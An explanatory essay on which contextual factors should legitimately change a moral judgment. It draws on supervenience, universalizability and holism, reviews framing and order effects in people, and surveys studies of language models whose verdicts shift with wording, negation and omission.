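# Which contextual factors should change a moral judgment, and which count as bias

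## The question, and how changes in moral judgment are measured

A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permitted, or that a person deserves blame or praise. People judge an act differently when they learn more about it. Psychologists have also looked for, and in some cases found, changes caused by the wording of the story describing the act, the story that came before it, or the mood of the person judging. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, change their verdicts too, and people increasingly ask them about quarrels with friends, partners and colleagues. Good judgment requires some of these changes, while others are errors. For a fair number of factors, philosophers and psychologists disagree about which they are.

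### Facts, presentation and circumstances

Suppose Maya promises to drive her neighbour Tom to the airport. She does not turn up, and Tom misses his flight. Most people who hear only this will say that Maya did something wrong.

If we add that Maya was in hospital because a car had hit her the evening before, few people will still blame her. This addition changes a fact about the case, meaning something true of the act, the agent, the people affected or the outcome.

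Two readers could also be given the version without the hospital, with only the wording changed. One reads that Maya "did not keep her promise to Tom", the other that she "left Tom stranded". If the second reader blames Maya more, the cause is a presentational factor, meaning how someone tells a case or asks about it while the facts stay the same. Presentational factors include wording, the order of cases and the choice of narrator. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by a presentational factor. *Framing Effects*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, applies the term more broadly, to any irrelevant feature of a situation that systematically influences a judgment, including the judge's own emotions. The narrower sense is more useful here because mood and wording raise different questions.

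Finally, an experimenter can keep the facts and wording of a case the same but put the reader in a room that smells of rotting food. If the smell makes the reader's judgment harsher, it is a circumstantial factor, a condition of the person or system judging that is not part of the case. For a language model, unrelated text in the same conversation is also a circumstantial factor.

Changing the wording of a case can also change the facts that readers infer. "Left Tom stranded" hints that Tom had no other way to the airport, and perhaps that Maya did not much care. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) argue that moral judgment is inherently sensitive to context. They contrast cold-blooded murder with killing in a rage, and a "massacre of innocent civilians" with "collateral damage". The murder pair differs in a fact, the killer's state of mind.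 The civilian pair differs in vocabulary, but the words also imply different intentions, since "massacre" suggests that someone meant to kill the civilians and "collateral damage" suggests that nobody did. A reader who reacts differently to the two phrases may be responding to that implied fact.

Experimenters therefore have to check that a rewording changes only the wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used a language model to produce altered versions of 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who is at fault. Two human reviewers then read 100 of the altered posts. Both judged that all 100 preserved the central moral conflict, and 94% passed all of their checks. The failures were small, such as a shift in tone or an oddly placed sentence. This is a decent result, though a shift in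 tone might hint at someone's character.

### Why sensitivity to context is not itself a fault

A good judge sometimes has to change a verdict. In the hospital case, someone who kept blaming Maya after hearing about the accident would be a worse judge for not changing their mind. Three ideas from moral philosophy help explain what consistency requires and how much variation it allows.

The most basic of them is supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act matched the theft in every other detail, including the sum, the method, the clients' faith in him, how he spent the money and everything that followed, it seems that the second act could not be right. Earlier moral philosophers,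 including Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore, had used the idea, but the name "supervenience" follows the usage of R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher. Hare noted that if a speaker denied supervenience by calling one act right and another wrong while insisting that they were alike in every other respect, listeners would at first be puzzled and then begin to suspect that the speaker was misusing the words.

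Supervenience requires only that a judge who gives two cases different verdicts can point to some other difference between them, and the hospital counts as one. It does not limit how many things can matter. Philosophers disagree about what the "other difference" has to be. If it must be a difference in natural facts, then cases involving gods or spirits might be counterexamples. If any difference will do, the claim becomes trivial, since a moral difference is itself a difference. The disagreement matters in practice because a person who wants to excuse a biased verdict can nearly always find some difference between two cases.

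Hare's doctrine of universalizability rules out one such excuse, that it is me this time and you the next. A person who makes a moral judgment about one case commits herself to the same judgment about any case with the same general features, whoever occupies the roles. *Richard Hare*, a short profile of the philosopher, uses a promise as an example. If I say that it is wrong for me to break a particular promise to you, but not wrong for you to break it to me in exactly the same situation with our roles reversed, I have reasoned badly.

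In Hare's own example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B may simply decide to have A locked up. But if B says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which C ought to have him locked up too, which he is unlikely to welcome. Hare later tried to derive a version of utilitarianism from this kind of argument, and many philosophers thought the argument could not support that much. The weaker requirement that swapping the names should not change the verdict does not depend on his utilitarianism.

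Hare also distinguished universal rules from general ones. A rule is universal if it mentions no particular individuals, and it is more general the wider the class of acts it covers. "Always give true evidence on oath" is much less general than "Always tell the truth", but equally universal. So a judge can consider as many details as she likes and still judge universally.

Holism about reasons goes further. It is the view that a feature can count in favour of an act in one context and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way, depending on the company. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a set of seminar notes, includes an example closer to Maya's case from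 Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender. Promising to do something usually gives me a reason to do it, but Dancy holds that a promise someone forced out of me gives me no reason at all. If Tom got Maya to promise him the lift by threatening to hurt her dog, then on Dancy's view her promise gives her no reason to turn up, not even a weak one that her other reasons outweigh.

Dancy's opponents reply that his description of the reason is incomplete. They think the reason in the ordinary case was that Maya *freely* promised, and that this fuller fact counts the same way wherever it occurs. Dancy answers that once the reason includes such conditions, its description could grow to include nearly everything about the act, and nobody could use it to decide anything. The seminar notes express doubt about this, on the grounds that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions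 for any of Dancy's cases. If that is right, it is more feasible to write down which facts about a promise matter.

On the question of bias, the two camps are closer than they sound, since both agree that the threat changes what Maya ought to do. In *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book of the same name, Chappell (2005) makes the similar point that "circumstances alter cases" is a platitude everybody accepts, so it cannot be what sets Dancy apart. Holism is also compatible with supervenience, because supervenience concerns two cases that are alike in every respect, while holism concerns one feature that appears in cases that differ elsewhere. Dancy thought he was opposing Hare because he read universalizability as implying that a reason in one case must count the same way in every other. Other philosophers dispute that reading, and Hare's distinction between universal and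 general rules gives them some support, since a rule about promises can include an exception for threats without naming any individual.

A promise can settle one case and make no difference in the next because something else changed. Anyone who tests judges, human or artificial, therefore has to look at what else changed before marking a judge as inconsistent.

### Three tests for whether a factor ought to matter

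The three tests below turn these ideas, and two others, into questions one can ask about an experiment. The tests' names are used here for convenience and are not established terms in the literature.

The *same-facts test* requires that two cases alike in every morally relevant fact get the same verdict. It comes from a version of supervenience that the philosopher James Klagge set out in 1988 as a claim about judgments. On this version, people make a mistake if they treat two circumstances as morally different while believing them identical in all the underlying respects. The test can show that one of two verdicts must be given up, but not which one.

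The *evidence test* applies to cues that are not morally relevant in themselves. Such a cue may properly change a verdict if it gives good evidence about a morally relevant fact. The idea comes from the general theory of evidence, which holds that an observation supports a claim when the observation is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

The *reflection test* is whether the judge would accept the factor's influence after seeing both versions side by side. It comes from John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we come to trust moral judgments when they hold up in comparison with one another and with our principles.

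This report applies all three tests to each factor in the sections that follow, because the tests can give different results. Maya's hospital stay is a clear case, since the facts of the two stories differ and hardly anyone who compared them would want to take back the lighter verdict. The smell in the room fails all three tests, since it is not part of the case, has no bearing on what Maya did, and would embarrass anyone who learned of its influence. Wording is harder to classify. If Tom himself says that Maya left him stranded, his choice of word is weak evidence about how badly things went for him. If an experimenter picked the word by tossing a coin, it isn't evidence of anything, but the participant does not know about the coin and may be applying a habit that serves her well outside the laboratory.

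Research on models faces the same uncertainty. In some of their altered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva had the narrator add a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". They acknowledge that a changed verdict could reflect either a sensible response to new information (other people's opinions are worth something) or susceptibility to rhetoric, and that such additions mix the two. The tests also have other problems, chiefly over who decides which facts are relevant. These are easier to discuss after the cases have been described.

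### Measuring a change

Most studies of people use one of two designs. In a between-subjects design, the experimenter randomly assigns each participant to read one version of a case, then compares the groups' average judgments. For example, half the participants read that Maya did not keep her promise, and half read that she left Tom stranded. Psychologists usually study the best-known framing effect this way, describing the same outcome of an epidemic as either lives saved or lives lost. Because nobody sees both versions, participants can't work out what the experiment is about and adjust their answers. However, a difference between the averages doesn't show which participants would have judged otherwise had they read the other version.

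In a within-subjects design, the same person judges every version, so researchers can see directly whether that person's judgment changes. But participants who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, and the first version may affect how they read the second. Because participants can compare the versions, the design comes closer to the reflection test but is worse at capturing unguarded reactions.

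Experimenters can partly avoid this choice when they test language models. They can give a model one version, then give the same model the other version in a new conversation with no record of the first.

When participants answer on a scale, researchers usually report the size of a difference as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose that people rate Maya's blame from 1 to 7. One group averages 5.0, the other 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by 1.5 gives a d of 0.4. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.4 the groups overlap a great deal: if you drew one person at random from each, the one from the harsher group would give the higher rating about 61% of the time (assuming that ratings follow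 a bell curve). Researchers also can't tell from d alone whether anyone crossed the line from "permitted" to "wrong", since an average can shift when many people move slightly within the range of mild disapproval.

When verdicts fall into fixed categories, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict reverses when one factor changes. Studies of models routinely use it, but it is easy to misread because of how the models work.

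A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt (the text a user or experimenter enters), it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. It draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favor the most likely options. At ordinary settings, a model that gives similar probabilities to blaming and excusing Maya may blame her on one run and excuse her on the next.

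Some flips would therefore happen even if nothing had changed. The noise floor is the rate at which a judge reverses its verdict when asked the identical question again. Suppose an experimenter gives a model 1,000 cases, rewords each one, and finds that 80 verdicts reverse, a flip rate of 8%. When she asks about the original cases a second time, word for word, 60 verdicts reverse, a rate of 6%. The rewording has added perhaps 20 reversals in 1,000, so the model has shown little sensitivity to wording. With only 100 cases, the gap would be two verdicts, and she could conclude nothing from it.

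The direction of the reversals also matters, because noise tends to push verdicts both ways in similar numbers. If nearly all of the 80 reversals had gone from excusing to blaming, the rewording would look much more like the cause, even at a reversal rate of 8%.

Real figures for small edits resemble the invented ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their posts to four models released in 2024 and 2025, all since superseded, at a fairly low temperature of 0.4. The edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added a morally irrelevant sentence. Across the four models, 7.5% of verdicts flipped, about equally in each direction. Repeated runs on the unedited posts gave differing verdicts for between 4% and 13% of them, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within the noise.

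That conclusion slightly favors the models, because noise and flips are measured differently. The paper's noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original text did not all agree. A flip is a single verdict on an edited text that differs from the majority of those three runs. Three runs have more chances to disagree than a single verdict has to flip. On a post where a model's verdict varies between two options, chance alone would produce only a third to two thirds as many flips as disagreements among the three runs, so the average floor of 8.3% falls to somewhere between 3% and 5.5% when measured the same way as flips. Noise could still account for all of DeepSeek V3's flips (8.2%, with a published floor of 13.4%), but not for all of those by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (7.3%, with a published floor of 3.9%). Small edits probably do change a few verdicts in a hundred, at least in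 the steadier models.

Flips are also more common in close cases. The researchers took 200 of the posts, asked each model about every one fifteen times, and scored how scattered the answers were. The score was normalised entropy, −Σ(p log p) / log 5, where p is the share of answers that fell on each of five possible verdicts. It is 0 when all fifteen answers agree and 1 when they spread evenly over the five verdicts. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157. Edits of all kinds changed the verdict more often on posts with scattered answers. At a score of about 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip was between 15% and 25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was between 35% and 55%. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on which cases the experimenter chose. A study full of hard dilemmas will make any judge look inconsistent, and flip rates from different sets of cases are not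 comparable.

People have a noise floor too, though researchers have measured it much less often. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) call the stability of moral judgment over time a relatively neglected subject. They asked participants to judge the same acts in a series of sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, on three occasions six to eight days apart. A person who gives a new answer after a week may have reconsidered, so some of what looks like noise in people could be reasoning. A model that answers the same prompt in two fresh conversations has no time between them to reconsider. Most framing experiments on people ask each participant a given question only once and report a difference between groups. Random assignment and a large enough sample can separate that difference from chance without a noise floor. This makes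 it hard to compare a d from a human study with a flip rate from a model and tell whether the people or the model are more easily swayed.

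## The same outcome described as lives saved or lives lost

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of a framing effect. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. Everyone read the same introduction and question, "Which of the two programs would you favor?", but one group read the outcomes described as lives saved and the other as lives lost. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports the options and results given below.

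| Wording | Certain program | Gamble | Share choosing the certain program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 72% |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain programs have the same outcome. The two gambles are also the same. Anyone who prefers the certain program in one wording therefore seems committed to preferring it in the other. Yet most people chose the certain program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about lives lost. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, so the expected number of survivors gives no reason to prefer either program.

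Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found a similar effect in 1996 with the trolley case, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and someone can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Demaree-Cotton (2014) reports in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people were more willing to agree with pulling the lever when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. All of them knew that if the lever was pulled, five people would live and one would die. Here "save" and "kill" refer to two different consequences of one act, whereas in the disease problem "200 saved" and "400 die" describe a single outcome by its survivors or by its dead.

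### How large the effect is

McDonald and colleagues pooled the published experiments on positive and negative wordings of moral cases. They began with 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment had to describe the same moral case once positively and once negatively, with the same expected outcome. The case had to concern harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, social duties or purity. They excluded experiments that changed the facts (such as the number of workers on the track), studied mood, involved decisions that affected only the participant, or asked for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment.

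The average effect was d = 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to a different group, and d = 0.67 in the smaller set where the same people read both wordings. These numbers are on different scales, because the first is divided by how much people differ in their judgments and the second by how much they differ in their changes of judgment. The larger number therefore doesn't mean that reading both wordings makes people easier to sway.

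The original experiment found an unusually large effect. By a standard conversion, 72% against 22% corresponds to a d of about 1.2. Across 116 results from the unmodified disease problem, McDonald and colleagues found an average d of 0.55, roughly what one would see if 62% chose the certain program in one group and 38% in the other.

Even that average is probably too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Small studies with small effects were scarce in the data, and many results were suspiciously close to the conventional threshold for statistical significance. To correct for the missing studies, the researchers added 93 hypothetical results, enough to make the spread of effects symmetrical, and the average fell to 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28). In the disease problem, an effect of that size would mean about 55% against 45%. The correction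 is rough, since small studies can find larger effects for reasons other than selective publication, but the true average is likely well below the published one.

The effect was about as large in students as in other people, and online as in the laboratory. It was slightly smaller when no lives were at stake (0.43, compared with 0.51), but that difference could be due to chance. It is less clear how far the effect extends beyond cases like the original. Of the 243 results in one comparison, 116 came from the disease problem itself, 91 from variants with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe, and only 36 from other kinds of moral case. McDonald and colleagues report no separate average for these 36, but their other averages imply one near 0.3 before any correction for publication bias. This estimate counts every result equally, whereas their analysis gave larger studies more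 weight.

The disease problem may also not measure moral judgment at all, since it asks which program people *favor*. McDonald and colleagues included it despite their rule against mere choices because they count a medical decision on someone else's behalf as a moral judgment. But a participant might think both programs permissible and equally good, and let the wording decide between them. She would then choose differently in the two frames without believing that the same act was both right and wrong.

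### Whether framing makes moral judgments unreliable

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher and one of the authors of the meta-analysis, had already used framing effects in an argument against moral intuitionism. Intuitionists hold that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. One might simply see that torturing a child is wrong, for example, and need no argument for it. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, Sinnott-Armstrong's argument runs:

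1. If we form our moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they need support from inference to be justified.
2. Wherever framing effects influence our moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects influence our moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We should be aware of this influence.
5. So in all those situations, our moral intuitions need support from inference to be justified.

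The second premise depends on something like the same-facts test, because a person who would call pulling the lever wrong under one wording and permissible under an equivalent one must be mistaken in one of those two judgments.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but thinks the second is too strong, because a frame can influence intuitions without making them unreliable. We still trust our eyesight, for example, even though it is sometimes wrong. On her revised version, intuitions are unreliable only if they are *sufficiently likely to be determined* by the frame, meaning that the person would have reached an incompatible verdict if the frame alone had been different. The third premise then has to make the quantitative claim that this is sufficiently likely in many circumstances.

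Demaree-Cotton estimated how many people's verdicts depend on the frame by taking the difference between groups. If 90% of people approve of an act under one frame and 20% under another, she infers that 70% would have answered differently under the other frame. She applied this method to seven sets of experiments and found that, where a framing effect existed, an average of about 80% of people would have given the same verdict either way. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn.

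She adds that this figure may overstate how easily people are usually swayed. Researchers tend to use strange dilemmas with no obvious answer, and studies outside ethics suggest that framing matters less, or not at all, when people hold strong attitudes. For example, few people would change their minds about torturing a child because the question was reworded.

McDonald and colleagues object that she left out many studies and that her method is flawed. They argue that a difference between two groups isn't the probability that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that it hides differences between people and between kinds of judgment. I think the objection to her method is right, but their account of her survey is not quite accurate. They describe it as mainly about positive and negative wording, but most of her entries concern the order in which people read cases,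 and none contrasts lives saved with lives lost. She deliberately excluded the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's study because their questions were about what to choose or do. Some evidence supports separating such questions from questions about whether an act is wrong. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, found that people judged sacrificing someone for a greater good more harshly when asked what the agent should do than when asked whether the act was wrong.

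### How many people actually switch

The disease problem shows the flaw in the method most clearly. Each participant saw only one wording, so nobody observed how they would have answered the other. Suppose 22% of people would choose the certain program under both wordings and 28% would gamble under both. The remaining 50% would choose the certain program when they read about lives saved and gamble when they read about lives lost. Then 72% would choose the certain program under the first wording and 22% under the second, which is exactly the published result.

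A very different population would produce the same group totals of 72% and 22%. Suppose that 72% of people switch in the usual direction, 22% switch in the *opposite* direction, and 6% always gamble. The opposite switchers gamble when they read about lives saved but take the certain program when they read about deaths. Now 94% of people switch, but the difference between the groups is still only 50 points because the opposite switchers partly cancel out the others.

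If a share p of one group and a share q of the other give a certain answer, the share of people who would switch answers is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. In one of Demaree-Cotton's entries, 88% of one group and 66% of the other gave the same verdict. She puts the chance of a switch at 22%, the difference between the groups, but that is only the minimum, and the chance could be as high as 46%.

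Her calculation is correct if nobody switches in the opposite direction, and she says she expects nobody to. This is reasonable as a claim about the influence of wording, since it is hard to see why mentioning deaths would push many people toward the program with certain deaths. But people who are nearly indifferent may also change their answers at random. If everyone answered each version of the disease problem independently at random, with a 72% chance of choosing the certain program in one wording and a 22% chance in the other, 62% would give different answers to the two, and some of those differences would be noise rather than an effect of the wording.

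The error rate also differs from the switch rate. Someone who would switch is wrong under only one of the two wordings, assuming that one verdict is correct. If 20% of people would switch, the average error rate across the two wordings is therefore at least 10%. Even the 94% in the disease problem guarantees an error rate of only 47%, barely above Sinnott-Armstrong's threshold. People who never switch may be consistently wrong, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% measures how stable their verdicts are, not how often they are true.

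Framing effects of the usual size therefore don't seem enough by themselves to show that moral intuitions in general are too unreliable to trust. McDonald and colleagues reply that moral mistakes can end friendships or deepen political divisions, so even a small amount of unreliability may be too much. They acknowledge that how much is too much is a moral question. It would also help to know whether framing sways everyone occasionally or a minority nearly every time, but only 19 of the 109 articles in the meta-analysis gave the same participants both wordings.

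### Whether the two wordings carry the same information

Everything so far assumes the wordings are equivalent. McDonald and colleagues cite several researchers who have debated this, including Sher and McKenzie (2006) and Mandel (2014). Two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still lead a sensible listener to different conclusions.

This could happen if the description is incomplete. In the disease problem, the description of the certain program mentions 200 people who will be saved and leaves out the other 400. If a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, the program is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. If she takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the program is worse than the gamble. She should then choose the certain program in the first wording and the gamble in the second, which is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found. They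 tell readers in the introduction to assume an "exact scientific estimate", which counts against this reading, though some readers may still not take the numbers as exact.

The speaker's choice of words can also be evidence. Outside a laboratory, an official who says a program will save 200 people is probably recommending it, and one who says 400 will die is probably warning against it. By the evidence test, a listener who trusts the official may reasonably give that some weight. Random assignment of the wording removes this evidence, as the coin toss did in Maya's case, but participants may not realise that.

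McDonald and colleagues reply that this defence has to be made case by case, and that if judgments shift between frames that really are equivalent, they are still unreliable. Both points are fair. However, they checked equivalence by confirming that the two versions had the same expected outcome, and readers could still have inferred something more.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe an experiment that does rule out an incomplete description as the explanation. In one case, Carl sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is in the way. Every participant read that this would save the five and kill the fisherman. They rated their agreement that Carl should make the noises, with the result described either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed".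 Nobody had to guess what happened to the people the question left out, but the wording still affected the ratings of people without philosophical training.

The speaker's choice of words is harder to exclude, because a question that mentions only the dead fisherman may sound like a hint. In a discussion of the study, one philosopher suggested that "killed" might make readers think of an intention to kill. The researchers answered that nothing in the story suggests Carl has such an intention, and that even if he did, it shouldn't settle whether he ought to divert the shark. The philosopher replied that acts intended to kill are usually bad, so readers are still responding to something morally relevant, even if their reaction is mistaken in this case. The researchers agreed that the reaction might be a good rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

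I think that is the best version of the defence. It explains why wording influences people and why responding to it may serve them well in ordinary conversation. But it doesn't justify giving two verdicts on Carl, because a reader who knows every relevant fact learns nothing more from the word "killed".

The same experiment bears on whether training in philosophy reduces framing effects. Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. The largest effect came from a case modelled on the disease problem, and it appeared in both groups. The saved-or-killed wording of the shark case had a clear effect only on laypeople. Philosophers may be less susceptible to that wording, but the evidence is weak. One of the researchers acknowledged that the shark result would not survive a correction for the number of tests they ran. Averaged over all the cases, the framing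 effect was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

Knowing about the effect may not make it go away. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, reports that when he looks at both versions of the disease problem, the certain program still seems right in the first and the gamble in the second, even though it also seems to him that the right answer can't differ between them. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists after you measure the lines. He thinks framing effects show that our intuitions contradict each other, not that they are unstable, since each may be steady.

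The reflection test is whether the judge would accept the factor's influence. Knobe's two reactions fail it because his third intuition is that the factor shouldn't influence him, even though both reactions survive a side-by-side comparison. He still has to resolve the contradiction, and he can't work out which program to choose just by noticing it.

### Lives saved and lives lost in language models

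Language models show the same pattern, sometimes more strongly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all released in 2024 or 2025. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a guaranteed option that kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble that kept everything or nothing. Every scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording, and each model answered 120 times per wording, always in a new conversation.

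All six models chose the certain option less often when the outcomes were described as lives lost. The gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose it 97% of the time when the wording was about lives saved and 70% when it was about lives lost. GPT-4.1 went from 100% to 38%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 84% to 5%. Tversky and Kahneman's participants showed a gap of 50 points, and the average in later studies corresponds to about 24 points. The comparison with people is loose because 120 answers from one model are not like answers from 120 people, but the models' gaps are far larger than sampling variation alone would produce.

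The researchers then let each model open two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards described the two options, covering matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. One described outcomes as things kept and another as things lost, so a model could see both wordings. Every model's gap shrank with two cards. GPT-4.1's fell from 62 points to 11, and to 4 with four cards. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards but rose to 66 with four.

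This is encouraging for some of the models, but it doesn't show that fuller information removes the framing effect. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which would draw a model toward the certain option under either wording. The models already chose that option almost every time under gain wording, so only the rate under loss wording could rise much. A comparison with 198 students is also inconclusive. Those who opened at most one card showed a 19-point gap and those who opened more showed no clear gap, but the students chose how much to read, and all of them saw the gain scenarios first.

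Reasoning before answering may help more. Chandramouli and Gernand asked their models to answer directly and turned off Gemini's thinking step. They report that Ge and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and found that the framing affected conversational models but not reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also describe a study of seven models by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which stating a probability as a gain or a loss changed the advice in about a third of high-stakes cases. Most of those changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were reversals.

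### "Should", "should not" and the pull of "no"

One can also reword a moral question by negating it. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob it, or with the statement that he should not. Two other wordings also mentioned his goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store". Each model answered each wording 30 times.

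Elkins and Chun counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the act. By this measure, four small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) endorsed the act 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The same change in wording raised the rate from 25% to 34% for eight commercial models from American companies and lowered it from 37% to 21% for four models from Chinese companies.

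The small models mostly disagreed with whatever statement they saw, rejecting "should" 76% of the time and "should not" 77% of the time. Their answers therefore don't show that they favored robbery whenever someone told them it was wrong. A person who thought an act permissible but not required could consistently reject both statements. But when two trained annotators read 198 of the models' responses, which included written reasons, they found only one that expressed this view.

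The annotators also found that 39 of 102 apparent endorsements were not endorsements, and in 25 of those the reasoning opposed the act. When Elkins and Chun used these labels to estimate the rate of genuine support across all the models, they got 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not". By the cruder measure, the average over the 16 models rises from about 28% to 42%. The annotated sample is small, but it suggests that much of the swing came from models misreading what they were agreeing or disagreeing with. The prompt contained no explicit question and no definition of agreement, and the models had to answer before giving their reasons. The confusion is still serious for a user who acts on the one-word answer, but it is a different fault from having unstable moral views.

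Newer and larger models generally did better across all four wordings. Elkins and Chun scored each model by the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates, where 0 means the wording made no difference and 1 means a complete reversal. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.18, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, close to the worst of the small models. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, and the version that does not scored 0.47. These scores all use the cruder measure, and the two longer wordings change more than a "not".

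Other researchers had already found a tendency to answer "no" in larger models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 among the models, which either gave advice or answered as if they were research participants. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In the other moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting.

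In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the question but kept the physical act the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", and people did not. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she should report a colleague, and someone else in the same position asks whether she should keep quiet. A model that leans toward "no" will tend to discourage the first from reporting and encourage the second to report. This fails the same-facts test, and it is hard to see how the choice of question could provide evidence that justifies the difference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers.

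Omission bias is a harder case, because whether someone acts or lets something happen is a fact about the situation, and many philosophers think it matters morally. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate a preference for inaction itself, using 218 pairs of scenarios they built so that doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version he waits for your instruction, and in the second he will go ahead unless you stop him. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

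The rate of such double "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Larger models in the same family had lower rates. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemini 2.0 Flash erred in the other direction, answering "yes" to both versions 23% of the time. The average rate across the eight models was 30% on these scenarios, which Lee and colleagues had selected as likely to expose the bias, and 17% on a random selection.

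I'm not sure that every double "no" is an error. The friend has decided to do something different in each version, and someone might reasonably think that one shouldn't interfere with his decision in either. Inaction is also the "no" answer in both versions, so the design can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Lee and colleagues found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced double "no" answers and made verdicts more consistent overall, but in some cases it also produced more double "yes" answers.

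## The order of cases and judging them side by side

People can also judge an identically worded case differently depending on which case they judged just before it. Psychologists call this an order effect and have often studied it with two versions of the trolley case. In Switch, described earlier, someone can divert the trolley from five people to one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to shove a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

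Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, review experiments in which people were less willing to accept Switch if they had just judged Push, while judging Switch first did not affect their judgments of Push. Demaree-Cotton gives figures from one of these experiments, by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008). Of the participants who judged Switch first, 94% found diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% of those who had already judged Push. Just under half accepted pushing the man in either order.

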